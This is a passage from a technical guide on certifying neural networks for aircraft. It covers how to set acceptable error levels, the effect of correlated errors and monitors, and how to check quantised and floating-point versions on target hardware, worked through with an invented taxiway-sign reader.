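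Experts set the levels that other methods can't. A pilot can judge how often the display may show "unreadable" before crews stop looking at it, which can't be determined from a fault calculation. But experts tend to choose round numbers, and their views shift once they have seen a result. It helps to ask several experts separately, before testing, and to describe the consequence instead of the metric. For example, "Would you accept one wrong sign a month?" is easier to answer than a question about flip rates.

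An applicant will probably need all four. It could derive the limit on wrong signs from the safety assessment, use a baseline to see whether any network can meet it, and rely on pilots' judgement for the limit on "unreadable" answers. If the baseline is far worse than the derived limit, the applicant should change the design or restrict the operational design domain (ODD) rather than relax the limit.

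### A limit per frame for the taxiway signs

Suppose the safety engineers classify a wrong sign on the cockpit display as a major failure, which may occur once in 100,000 hours. The camera supplies 36,000 frames an hour. If a single wrong frame is enough to change the display, the limit per frame is

10⁻⁵ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 2.8 in 10 billion. Testing this directly would take about 11 billion independent frames without an error.

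Now suppose the display changes only after three consecutive wrong frames. If errors are independent, three in a row have probability p³, so

p³ ≤ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which gives p ≤ 6.5 × 10⁻⁴

The network may now misread 6.5 frames in 10,000, which is 2.3 million times as many as before, and about 4,600 error-free frames would be enough to show that it meets this limit. The five-frame rule described earlier would allow it to misread 1.2% of frames. The calculation is slightly cautious because it counts any three errors, even if the network gives three different wrong answers.

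Even the three-frame limit is strict compared with the earlier examples. A network that reads 95% of frames correctly exceeds it by a factor of 77, unless nearly all its errors are "unreadable" answers.

The applicant also has to define which hours the error rate covers. The figure of 36,000 frames per hour assumes that a sign is always in view, whereas the safety target refers to flight hours. If a two-hour flight passes 20 signs, each visible in 40 frames, the network reads only 400 frames per flight hour. The single-frame limit then becomes 2.5 in 100 million, which is 90 times as lenient. Both calculations are legitimate, but an applicant can easily overlook the mistake of measuring errors per hour of taxiing and comparing them with a limit per flight hour.

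### When errors come in runs

How much the use of several frames relaxes the requirement on each frame depends almost entirely on whether their errors are independent. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, describes two kinds of error in a sequence of images. One comes from an isolated weak point of the network, where changing a single pixel may restore the right answer, so the next frame is no more likely to be wrong than any other. The other occurs where training data were scarce or the task is inherently difficult. In that case the next frame will probably be wrong too, because it shows nearly the same scene.

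Let c be the chance that a wrong frame is followed by another. Three wrong frames in a row then have probability p·c² instead of p³, and the limit for three frames changes as follows:

| Chance that the next frame is also wrong | Permitted share of wrong frames |
|---|---|
| Same as for any frame (independent) | 6.5 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 2.8 in a million |
| 10% | 2.8 in 100 million |
| 50% | 1.1 in a billion |
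| 100% | 2.8 in 10 billion |

At 50%, the limit is only four times as high as for a single frame. In that case, a network that barely met the limit of 6.5 in 10,000 would display about three wrong signs every hour, while the target allows one in 100,000 hours.

c is much easier to measure than p³. The tester collects misread frames from recordings and counts how many are followed by another misread frame. If 400 of 1,000 are, c is about 40%, and the calculation that assumes independent errors can't be used.

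The separate requirement for whole encounters has to cover errors that persist in every frame, such as those caused by a leaning sign. At 10 signs per flight hour, the display may show a wrong reading for at most one sign in a million.

More sophisticated filters have the same weakness. Cima and colleagues note that the usual methods for combining measurements over time assume that errors average zero, have a known spread and are uncorrelated from one moment to the next. They recommend reducing persistent errors as far as possible, and testing for them by averaging the errors in separate parts of the input space.

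### Scaling with criticality

The same network can need very different limits in different products. Cima and colleagues classified the failures of a camera system that detects other aircraft, once as an adviser to a pilot and once as part of an autonomous aircraft:

| Failure | Advising a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Detection is lost, the system reports this, and no other aircraft is a threat | Minor | Minor |
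| Detection is lost without warning, but no other aircraft is a threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Detection is lost without warning while another aircraft is a threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

In the usual scheme, each step down or to the right in the table generally makes the permitted probability 100 times smaller. The limit is much looser when there is a warning, which is a good reason to set a looser limit for "unreadable" than for wrong readings of the taxiway signs.

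The classification for the advisory system assumes that pilots stay as alert to other aircraft as they would be without it. If they come to depend on the system, an unannounced loss becomes more dangerous even though the network hasn't changed. An applicant who sets a lenient limit on the assumption that pilots will notice should test that assumption with pilots who have used the system for some time.

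Criticality affects the evidence required as well as the acceptable level. EASA adjusts its objectives to the level of risk and asks for stricter independence of the test data in more critical applications. The required confidence could reasonably rise too, from 95% for a minor failure to 99% or more for a hazardous one, although EASA's learning objectives give no figures for it.

### Dividing the target across the system

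No realistic amount of testing can show that a network fails less than once in a billion hours. An applicant who assigns a network such a limit for the most serious failures is therefore setting a requirement that nobody can verify. The usual reply to this objection is that the network doesn't have to meet the limit alone, because redundancy, filtering and monitors can help the system meet it.

The taxiway example shows why the reply is attractive. The display is allowed to be wrong for one sign in a million, and demonstrating this would take about 3 million signs without an error. Suppose the designers add a check that compares each reading with the aircraft's position on an airport map and rejects 99% of wrong readings. The network and its frame filter are then allowed to misread one sign in 10,000, which would take a large but feasible test of about 30,000 signs to demonstrate.

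However, the 99% figure must hold for the errors the network actually makes. Signs reading "A" and "A with a left arrow" often stand close together, so a map check can't distinguish which one is in the camera image. If half of the network's errors are such confusions and the check misses them all, it catches less than half of the errors overall. The network's limit then falls to 2 signs in a million, and the check helps very little. The applicant should therefore measure the check's success on real misreadings, not on random wrong signs.

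Redundant networks raise the same difficulty. Paul and colleagues propose three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each with its own network to estimate the aircraft's lateral position and heading. If each network failed independently in one of 1,000 landings, all three would fail together once in a billion landings. If only 1% of each network's failures had a cause that made all three fail, they would fail together once in 100,000 landings, or 10,000 times as often.

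Errors in the three views could have common causes, since darkness and a wet runway affect all three cameras. The public images used to train the example network come from a single simulated camera on the right wing, so an applicant can't use them to measure how often errors in the three views coincide. That would require simultaneous recordings from all three positions.

The proposed flight management system announces a failure when all three estimates disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. This would catch three unrelated errors but miss an error that all three networks share. The 10-cycle threshold also needs justification. At 10 cycles per second, an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second would travel 60 metres before the announcement. With a one-degree heading error, it would drift sideways by about a metre, which may be acceptable on a wide runway.

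Cima and colleagues are sceptical of designs in which a simple, trusted monitor supervises a network that has no guarantees of its own. One standard for uncrewed aircraft, ASTM F3269-17, describes such a design, but they note that EASA does not recognise it as an acceptable means of compliance. Their first concern is that the fallback may be unsafe. A taxiing aircraft can brake when the monitor raises an alarm, but stopping on an active runway may be more dangerous than continuing. The monitor may also have to be as complex as the network, because it must be able to detect aircraft itself to recognise that the network has missed one. Even a perfect monitor only detects failures and doesn't ensure that the network works often enough to be useful.

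They conclude that the network, its filter and the detector for out-of-distribution inputs should together receive a high assurance level, and that adding a safety monitor cannot lower that level. The applicant can still divide the probability among these parts, but must develop and verify all of them rigorously and estimate how often the detector misses an out-of-distribution input.

The reply to the objection is therefore convincing for the taxiway display, where the fallback is a blank field and two pilots who can look out of the window. It is much weaker for an autonomous aircraft that has no safe fallback and whose sensors share the same view. For catastrophic failures, the objection still largely holds, which is consistent with EASA's decision to exclude networks from the two highest assurance levels for now.

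### Levels by region of the operational design domain

A single limit for the whole ODD lets good results in common conditions offset bad ones in rare conditions. Guarantees from learning theory have the same problem because, as Cima and colleagues point out, they apply to the average over the whole input space.

The example network of Paul and colleagues shows how much an average can conceal. Trained on images from four conditions, it had the following errors on test images:

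| Condition | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Overcast | 2.7 |
| Morning | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 |
| Night | 15.7 |

The network's average error score over all test images is about 6.4. It would therefore pass a limit of 7, even though its error at night is more than twice that. The score also combines errors in position and heading, so a given value doesn't correspond to a particular danger. An applicant would need separate limits for position (in metres) and heading (in degrees) in each condition.

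Safety engineers can derive the separate thresholds that ISO requires for each part of the domain from the overall target, by weighting each region by how often it occurs:

Σ wᵣ · pᵣ ≤ P

where wᵣ is the share of signs that the aircraft meets in region r, pᵣ the limit there and P the overall limit. For the limit of one sign in 10,000 from the map-check example, the applicant might choose:

| Region | Share of signs | Limit on misread signs | Contribution to the total |
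|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | 90% | 5 in 100,000 | 4.5 in 100,000 |
| Very low sun | 9% | 3 in 10,000 | 2.7 in 100,000 |
| Very low sun and heavy rain | 1% | 2 in 1,000 | 2.0 in 100,000 |

The contributions add up to 9.2 in 100,000, just within the target. The rare regions have looser limits, so they also need fewer test images, which helps because such images are hard to collect.

The network could perform even worse in the rarest region and still meet the overall target. If it made no errors elsewhere, it could misread one sign in 100 in low sun and rain. In those conditions, pilots can hardly read the signs themselves and depend most on the display. The applicant should therefore also set a maximum error rate for any single region, based on what is tolerable for a crew in that region. If the network can't meet that maximum, the display can show "unreadable" there, or the ODD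 can exclude that combination of conditions.

How the applicant draws the regions also matters. In the runway example, merging night with overcast would dilute the bad result, while very small regions would contain too few images to support a conclusion. ISO requires a justification for such divisions so that they don't skew the evaluation. Measurable image properties make good boundaries because nobody has to decide case by case where an image belongs. Cima and colleagues suggest brightness, contrast and the amount of texture, calculated for parts of an image where necessary, since a bright image can still contain an aircraft in a dark corner.

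### Passing many tests at once

Ten regions and four types of disturbance give 40 limits. If the network must meet all of them, the risk of wrongly approving it doesn't grow with the number of tests. A network that is too unreliable in one region has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that region, and having to pass the other tests can't raise its chance of approval.

Requiring a network to pass all 40 tests can exclude sound networks. If a sound network has a 95% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only a 13% chance of passing all 40. The applicant will then be tempted to dismiss an occasional failure as a statistical accident, and may well be right. Larger samples are a better solution because they can raise a sound network's chance of passing each test. If that chance is 99.9%, the network has about a 96% chance of passing all 40.

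If the applicant uses the 40 upper bounds together, for example by adding them up in the weighted formula, each bound needs a higher confidence level. At 95% confidence each, the chance that all 40 hold may be as low as 13%. Raising the confidence of each to 99.875% keeps the chance that at least one is wrong below 5%. If no trial fails, this takes a little more than twice as many trials.

Testing many networks is more dangerous than testing many regions. If a developer submits 20 inadequate networks, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, and the applicant should report every attempt.

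### Limits for the other metrics

The safety target limits wrong outputs, but the applicant also needs levels for metrics that measure change, such as the flip rate and the performance drop. If at most a share L of disturbed images may be wrong, and a share e is already wrong without the disturbance, each of these two metrics may be at most L − e. For example, if L is 6.5 in 10,000 and e is 2 in 10,000, the limit is 4.5 in 10,000. This limit is stricter than necessary for the flip rate, because flips can also correct errors.

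For a network that estimates a quantity, the applicant needs a value for ε in EASA's stability formula. Suppose an aircraft's wheels are allowed to deviate by up to 5 metres from their ideal path on the runway, and steering error takes up to 3 metres of that. This leaves 2 metres for the network's error. If its error on undisturbed images stays within 1.4 metres, ε can be 0.6 metres. Adding the errors directly is the safe choice, as in the rotation example, because they may persist.

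Attacks don't fit this scheme, since nobody can say how many attacks occur per flight hour. The applicant can set a perturbation size that an attacker could plausibly achieve and require the network to withstand it on a certain share of images. Both numbers depend on a security assessment and ultimately on judgement.

### Levels in published work

Published figures are a mixture of performance targets, monitor settings and values chosen to illustrate a method:

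| Level | Source | What kind of level it is |
|---|---|---|
| 10% word error rate for air traffic speech, regardless of noise, accent and speech rate | EASA, MLEAP report | Performance target that also covers disturbed inputs |
| 95% accuracy in detecting aircraft damage | EASA, MLEAP report | Performance target |
| Complete fit to the ACAS Xu tables | EASA, MLEAP report | Performance target, based on the system being replaced |
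| 10 consecutive cycles of disagreement between three networks | Paul and colleagues | Monitor setting |
| Failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a car's emergency braking camera | Levy and Perl | Robustness level in a worked example |
| Failure probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁵ under random noise | Tit and colleagues | Robustness levels for trying out a test |

The speech target comes closest to a robustness level for a real aviation task, because it applies whatever the accent or noise. The recogniser that MLEAP tested on accented speech had word error rates around 90%, nine times the target. Even a system that met the target might not be safe. If errors are independent, a recogniser that gets 10% of words wrong transcribes only 35% of ten-word messages perfectly. Whether that is acceptable depends on which words it gets wrong, so a safety-based level would weight an error in a runway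 number differently from one in a greeting.

The MLEAP summary calls the 10% rate acceptable and explains the 95% target as detecting all or most of the damage, but it derives neither number from a hazard. The 95% target refers to accuracy, whereas the robustness tests reported average precision, which also penalises false alarms. An applicant would have to state which metric the 95% applies to, and whether it still applies when the image is blurred.

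EASA's objectives and the ISO draft prescribe no numerical levels. Cima and colleagues published their failure classifications, but EASA and Daedalean removed the fault tree and assurance levels from the public version of their report for confidentiality. Paul and colleagues' requirements for their runway network specify what it must calculate but set no maximum error. None of these documents contains a flip rate, an ε or a certified radius that an authority has accepted for an aircraft, so a new applicant has no precedent there to follow.

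### Changing a level after seeing the results

Fixing the acceptable level in advance prevents the applicant from adjusting it to match the network's results. The applicant could still make the network pass without changing the level, by narrowing the perturbation range, merging two regions or replacing the metric. The plan therefore has to fix the level, perturbation range, regions and metric together.

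An error limit can legitimately be raised when the system itself changes. Suppose the network misreads 6.8 frames in 10,000 when the limit is 6.5. Raising the limit to 7 because the difference is small would be wrong, since nothing about the aircraft has changed. But the designers could make the display wait for four consecutive frames instead of three. If errors are independent, this raises the limit to 41 in 10,000, but it also delays the display by a tenth of a second. The safety engineers have to approve the change and check again how often errors come in runs, because the higher limit is valid only if errors are independent.

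ISO's option of deriving a threshold from a baseline needs more care, because the developer has to look at results before choosing the number. The threshold is sound only if the baseline and the assessment use different data. More generally, Paul and colleagues want the data and activities for development kept separate from those for qualification, since developers who know the qualification data may produce a network that does well only on that data.

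If an acceptable level changes after a test, the applicant should record the old level, the test result and the reason for the change, and have someone outside the development team approve the new level. The applicant should then repeat the test on fresh data, because the images that prompted the change can't provide an independent test of the new level.

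## Checking the version that runs on the target hardware

The network that runs on the aircraft usually differs slightly from the one that passed the tests described so far. Developers train the network on powerful computers, then convert it into an inference model that suits the onboard computer's memory and speed. This conversion changes the outputs, usually by very little, so the applicant has to show that the converted network still meets its acceptable levels.

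### From the trained network to the inference model

The conversion can involve up to five steps:

1. Freezing turns the weights into constants and removes everything that only training needs, such as gradients.
2. Format conversion rewrites the network for the software on the target.
3. Pruning removes weights or whole neurons that contribute little.
4. Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits, for example as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers.
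5. Compilation translates the network into instructions for a particular processor, and may merge calculations or change their order.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, warn that differences between the training and onboard environments can cause subtle discrepancies unless developers control them rigorously. Several of EASA's objectives address this risk:

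| Objective | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| LM-06 | Document optimisations that may affect the network's behaviour, such as pruning and quantisation, and assess their impact |
| IMP-01 | Write the requirements for the conversion, including tolerances for comparing the two models' outputs |
| IMP-04 | Identify every transformation after training and validate its effect |
| IMP-06 | Verify that the transformations have not adversely altered the model's defined properties |
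| IMP-07 | Assess how differences between the training platform and the verification platform could affect the model |

EASA allows an optimisation during implementation only if it leaves the network's behaviour and performance unchanged. For any other optimisation, the applicant has to return to the learning process and verify the changed model there. EASA lists fixed-point arithmetic among the allowable optimisations and quantisation among those that may affect behaviour, but converting a network to fixed-point numbers is a form of quantisation, so the two categories overlap. In practice, whether an optimisation is allowable depends on how much change the tolerance permits.

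### Output tolerances and decision margins

An output tolerance τ is the largest permitted difference between the trained model f and the inference model g:

|gᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ τ for every output i

The size of the difference depends on the number of bits. Xu and Singh (2025) note in *Compression Aware Certified Training* that rounding changes a weight by at most half a quantisation step. With 8 bits and weights between −1 and 1, the step is 2/255, so each weight changes by at most 0.0039. A score that sums 100 of these weights can change by up to 0.39, but the rounding errors mostly cancel, so the typical change is about 0.023. With 4 bits, the typical change is nearly 0.4, more than the 0.30 lead in the earlier taxiway-sign examples.

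A decision changes only if the highest score falls below another one. In the worst case, the highest score drops by τ and its rival rises by τ, so a lead of more than 2τ is safe. The applicant can therefore compare the tolerance with the leads on the test data. Suppose 10,000 sign images give the following (invented) results:

| Tolerance τ | Lead that could disappear (2τ) | Images with no more than that lead |
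|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 140 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 1 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, 12 decisions in 10,000 could change, which is more than the 6.5 wrong frames in 10,000 that the three-frame display rule allowed. The applicant could tighten the tolerance to 0.001, or run the 12 images on the target hardware to see how many decisions change.

The comparison should also include perturbed images, because their leads are smaller. The brightness change and rotation in the earlier example reduce a lead of 0.30 to 0.07, and score differences within a tolerance of 0.04 could then reverse the decision.

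For a network that estimates a quantity, the trained model must meet a tighter limit on output changes than the inference model. To guarantee that the inference model's output changes by less than ε under a perturbation, the trained model's output must change by less than ε − 2τ, where τ is the tolerance. The factor of two arises because the models' outputs may differ by τ both before and after the perturbation. In the runway example, ε was 0.6 metres for the system in service, so with a tolerance of 0.1 metres, the trained model's output would have to change by less than 0.4 metres.

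Local robustness proofs can carry over in the same way. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves that if a pruned network's margin stays above 2τ throughout a region, the original network is robust there too. The same argument extends a proof for the trained model to the inference model. In the small network worked by hand earlier, the smallest margin at radius r was 0.2 − 4r. With τ = 0.01, that margin stays above 0.02 for any radius below 0.045, so the certified radius shrinks from 0.05 to 0.045.

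This only works if τ holds for every input in the region, which a comparison on test images can't establish. If none of 10,000 independent images exceeds the tolerance, the applicant can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.03% of such images would exceed it. EASA expects IMP-06 to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods.

### How quantisation and pruning affect robustness

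Accuracy on ordinary images can hide much of the damage. Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, quantised the weights of DeiT-s, an image classifier, and tested it on ImageNet photographs with low contrast or one of three kinds of noise, each at the highest severity:

| Bits per weight | Accuracy on clean images | Average accuracy under the four corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 79.9% | 34.0% |
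| 4 | 78.9% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.2% |

With 4-bit weights, the classifier loses less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images but 4.5 points on corrupted ones. The researchers chose the corruptions with the largest losses, so these are bad cases. They report a loss of only 0.15 points for another network, ResNet-50, on one type of noise, but its file shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes, so quantisation must have left most of the network unchanged.

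Using 8 bits does less harm, but the effect on a particular network is hard to predict. Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, tested 26 crowd-counting networks on four datasets with 23 types of corruption. For each of the 104 combinations of network and dataset, they measured how much the corruptions increased the counting error, as a percentage of the error on clean images. The median change in this increase was 0.04 percentage points when going from 32 to 16 bits and 1.91 points when going to 8 bits. With 8 bits, the increase was smaller in 60 combinations and larger in 44, which could easily be due to chance.

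Some changes were much larger than the median. On one dataset, 8-bit quantisation lowered the error of a small network called MCNN on clean images from 18.3 to 18.2 people, but raised its average error on corrupted images from 41.9 to 52.4. An applicant who repeated only the clean test would have concluded that the conversion was harmless.

Hasan and Peng measured these errors on a data-centre graphics processor but measured speed and energy use on a small embedded computer, compiling a separate version for each. An applicant would also have to measure the errors on the embedded computer, and should check that quantisation is worthwhile, since the 8-bit version was slower than the 16-bit one in 17 of the 104 measurements.

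Results from one task may not apply to another. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that 4-bit quantisation reduced accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, but only from 96.0% to 95.6% on traffic signs.

Moderate pruning can make a network more robust. Removing weights can lower the limit on how fast the output changes, and *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that this improves certified robustness for controllers trained by trial and error. The experimental results are weaker than the title implies. In a simulated hopping task, robustness improved only until about 40% of the weights were removed, after which the controller became worse at the task itself.

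Xu and Singh warn that networks trained for high certified accuracy tend to lose some of it when compressed. To counter this, they include compressed copies of the network in training. For quantisation, they search for the most harmful small change to the weights and train the network to withstand it. They report better accuracy and certified accuracy than earlier methods in most of their tests. However, an applicant would have to plan for this method before training starts.

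### When a proof fails in floating-point arithmetic

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A computer rounds after almost every step, so the deployed network is a slightly different function. For example, a 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, which is too few to store 2²⁴ + 1. Calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in 32 bits therefore gives 0, while subtracting first or using 64 bits gives 1.

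In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used this effect to sabotage networks. They added neurons that detect the precision or the order of addition and then change the network's answers. One such digit classifier was 98.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, and 0.11% accurate when the same software handled them one by one. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed both the network that reacted to precision and the hardest of the networks that reacted to order.

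Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for similar failures in a formally verified certifier that calculated without rounding. The certifier uses a guaranteed Lipschitz bound L and certifies a radius r if the margin m exceeds L·r. Such bounds are usually much too high, which might leave enough slack to absorb rounding errors.

For three ordinary 32-bit networks, Murray found pairs of inputs that refuted their robustness certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among ordinary test images found no false certificates at the radii normally used for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3.

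Murray then added a million to the value of every neuron in one layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding destroys much of the signal. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate and kept 9,549 certificates, of which the search refuted 24. The same change produced 204 false certificates for a clothing classifier and 370 for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

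Nobody would build such a network by accident, so these results matter most when an applicant buys a model or cannot rule out tampering. For a carefully developed network, rounding is a much smaller risk than an unrepresentative perturbation range. The applicant still has to show that the rounding errors are small, because a proof in real arithmetic does not cover them.

Murray's remedy adds a term to the certificate:

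m > L·r + E

where E is an upper limit on how much rounding can affect the comparison, at the original input and anywhere within the radius. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment gives a tighter value for E. The cost in certified accuracy varies:

| Network | Real arithmetic | 32-bit, worst-case E | 32-bit, tighter E |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
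| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST Balanced (characters) | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

For comparison, Murray tested ERAN, another verifier that accounts for rounding. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though the test left out some of the rounding.

With 16-bit arithmetic, neither tool certified any images. Hasan and Peng found that using 16 bits barely changed measured robustness, so the tools probably failed because of the worst-case calculation and not because of how the networks actually behave. An applicant who chooses 16-bit arithmetic may therefore have good test results but no proof of robustness.

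Murray's method has gaps that matter for avionics. A proof assistant checked the mathematics, but the certifier is an unverified Python program that handles only fully connected ReLU networks. The theory does not yet cover merged operations or hardware-specific routines.

Szász and colleagues recommend making execution deterministic. If the developer fixes the precision, the rounding rule and the order of every addition, a verifier can follow exactly the same steps. Fixed-point arithmetic is another option because its rounding error has a known limit. EASA notes that graphics processors can process instructions non-deterministically and will need their own guidance.

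### Reusing evidence and repeating tests

IMP-09 and IMP-10 apply regardless of the trained model's results, but IMP-07 does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target hardware. ISO's draft recommends statistical tests to confirm that a change in arithmetic or software does not violate the thresholds. These tests must account for changes to individual operations and to the order of calculations.

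EASA does not say how much of the earlier evidence an applicant can reuse. A reasonable division would be:

| Earlier evidence | What to do for the inference model |
|---|---|
| Perturbation specification and acceptable levels | Keep them |
| Flip rates and performance drops | Measure them again |
| Images found by attacks | Run them on the target, then attack the inference model too |
| Certified radii | Keep them if the proven margin exceeds 2τ throughout the region, otherwise verify again |
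| Very small failure probabilities | Estimate them again on an exact simulation of the target |
| Spread between retrained networks | Keep it, because conversion does not change the training process |

Quantisation can cause gradient masking, so attacks on the inference model need particular care. Testing the inference model on adversarial images made for the trained network helps to reveal masking, because those images do not depend on the inference model's gradients.

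Many tests are feasible on the target hardware, even though onboard computers are slow. Testing 10,000 sign images in all 2,501 combinations of brightness and angle takes about 25 million runs, or just under three days at 100 runs per second. The 3 billion runs needed to rule out a failure probability of one in a billion would take almost a year. For tests of that size, the applicant can use a simulator that reproduces the target's arithmetic bit for bit, and check a sample of its outputs against those from the real hardware.

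### Monitoring in operation

EASA wants the system to check during operation that its inputs stay within the ODD, its outputs stay within the specified performance limits and its confidence is high enough. The system must also record the results. The input check covers the range and distribution of each parameter.

Range checks are easy for quantities the aircraft measures, such as speed or image brightness, but they miss cases like the flickering LED signs. The applicant therefore also needs a detector that compares inputs with the training data.

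A single image can't reveal a change in distribution. Suppose the ODD assumes that 1% of signs appear in low sun and heavy rain, and an aircraft encounters five such signs among 100. If the encounters were independent, this would happen by chance in about one in 300 samples of that size. But a wet week at one airport could easily produce the same result, so the applicant should compare data from many aircraft over a whole season before concluding that the ODD is wrong.

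Monitoring inputs does not show whether the network still performs well. The ISO draft therefore requires developers to regularly collect representative data from service and test the network on it against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. At 10 signs per flight hour, confirming a limit of one misread sign in 10,000 takes about 3,000 flight hours without an error. Twenty aircraft flying eight hours a day would fly those hours in 19 days, but people would have to label 30,000 signs. Measuring the flip rate again takes less work because it requires no labels.

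The recordings must be a representative sample of frames from ordinary service. If the aircraft saves only frames on which the network had low confidence, their error rate is a poor estimate of the overall error rate, and the recordings will contain no errors that the network made with high confidence.

### After a change to the network or its surroundings

EASA distinguishes four kinds of change to an approved system. The table shows which of the main stability and robustness objectives apply again:

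| Change | Example | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Approval for another airport | LM-11 to LM-13, IMP-09, IMP-10 |
| Application | An aircraft detector that must also detect drones | LM-02, LM-11 to LM-13, IMP-09, IMP-10 |
| Development environment | A newer version of the training software | LM-02, LM-11 to LM-13, IMP-09, IMP-10 |
| Inference platform | A new onboard computer | IMP-09, IMP-10 |

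IMP-06 and IMP-07 apply in all four cases. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that changing the platform or development environment requires an impact analysis, and that the earlier certification does not carry over automatically.

EASA expects no change to the metrics and levels under LM-02 for another airport. The applicant should still check the perturbation ranges, because the new airport's signs may lean more or stand in poorer light.

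Retraining produces new weights, so measurements of the old network don't describe the new one. EASA's table doesn't list retraining as a separate category. The applicant can keep the specification, the acceptable levels and the test tools, but has to repeat the tests and proofs, convert the new network and test it again on the target hardware. Images that the old network misread in service are valuable for training, but developers can't also use the images they train on as test data.

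Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues propose repairing quantised networks in the field by sending them an extra component, as small as 6 kilobytes, that corrects the networks' scores. In their tests, a larger component recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points that DeiT-s had lost on low-contrast images. This may be a convenient repair for robots, but on an aircraft the applicant would have to show again that the corrected network meets its levels, because even a small update counts as a new model.

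A retrained network can also introduce errors at familiar airports. If the old and new networks each misread one sign in 10,000, but not the same ones, the error rate is unchanged, yet pilots will see wrong readings of signs that the display always read correctly before. The applicant should run both networks on the same images and examine every disagreement. For networks that keep learning in service, the ISO draft requires tests on both the old and the new data distributions, and the same rule makes sense after ordinary retraining.

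## Assembling and judging the certification evidence

By this stage the applicant has flip rates, proofs, probability estimates and retraining results, some for the trained network and some for the converted one. The authority must decide whether these results show that the product is acceptable. A result counts as evidence only if a reviewer can trace it to a safety requirement and see how it affects the safety assessment.

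### Tracing a result to a requirement

For the invented taxiway-sign reader, the trace for trained-model stability has eight links:

1. **Requirement.** The display may show a wrong sign once in 100,000 hours. Because it waits for three matching frames, the network may misread 6.5 frames in 10,000, provided that errors in successive frames are independent.
2. **Perturbation set.** Each image receives a random rotation, brightness change and noise pattern from the specified ranges.
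3. **Metric.** The tester measures the flip rate, with one random combination per image.
4. **Acceptable level.** The plan allots 2 of the 6.5 errors to undisturbed images, which leaves 4.5 in 10,000 for flips. The upper bound at 95% confidence must be below that.
5. **Test.** The tester uses one frame from each of 20,000 encounters with signs.
6. **Result.** Three readings change. The upper bound is 3.9 in 10,000, so the network meets the level.
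7. **Coverage argument.** The operational design domain (ODD) has 12 parameters with four levels each, or 1,056 pairs of values. Each image contains 66 pairs, so the test covers each pair 1,250 times on average. The applicant also reports the smallest count, because rare pairs may have only a few images.
8. **Feedback.** The safety engineers compare the results with the assumptions in their analysis.

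EASA requires this feedback for the final test performance of both the trained model and the inference model, and the applicant must explain any divergence between the metrics. This matters because a network can pass a test whose data undermine the limit it was tested against. For example, if 40% of the wrong frames in the recordings are followed by another wrong frame, the permitted share falls from 6.5 in 10,000 to less than 2 in a billion. Three flips in 20,000 images are then no longer useful evidence about the requirement, and the engineers have to redesign the display's filter or add another check.

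Every link in the chain of evidence also needs a version number. EASA treats the data sets and the tools that transform them as items under configuration control, so a reviewer should be able to find the exact network, images and software used to produce each result.

### The completed taxiway-sign table

The same trace, shortened, gives one row for each of the four properties. All results are invented.

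| Property | What the tester changes | Acceptable level | Result | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-algorithm stability (LM-11) | Random seed, training signs, some labels | All 20 retrained networks meet the flip-rate limit | Met by all 20 | Errors that all 20 networks share |
| Trained-model stability (LM-12) | Rotation, brightness and noise | Flip rate below 4.5 in 10,000 | Met: 3 flips in 20,000, bound 3.9 in 10,000 | Rare combinations of three or more conditions |
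| Robustness (LM-13) | Very low sun with heavy rain | Misread signs below 2 in 1,000 | Not met: 1 in 2,000, bound 2.4 in 1,000 | Unfamiliar typefaces and attacks, which need their own limits |
| Inference model (IMP-09, IMP-10) | The same conditions, on the target hardware | Scores within 0.001 of the trained model's, and the same limits | Largest difference 0.0007, 3 flips, 1 misread sign in rain | Inputs on which the difference exceeds 0.001 |

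The network misread only 0.5 signs in 1,000 in the rain, a quarter of the limit of 2 in 1,000, but 2,000 encounters are too few to rule out a rate above the limit. The applicant can't keep adding encounters until the bound falls below the limit, but it could plan a new test with 5,000 fresh encounters, in which up to four misread signs would be acceptable. A network with a true rate of 0.5 in 1,000 would pass that test about 89% of the time. Alternatively, the applicant could have the display show "unreadable" in these conditions or remove these conditions from the ODD.

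The inference model only narrowly meets the flip-rate limit. One more flip on the target hardware would have raised the bound to 4.6 in 10,000, above the limit that the trained network met.

### The completeness check

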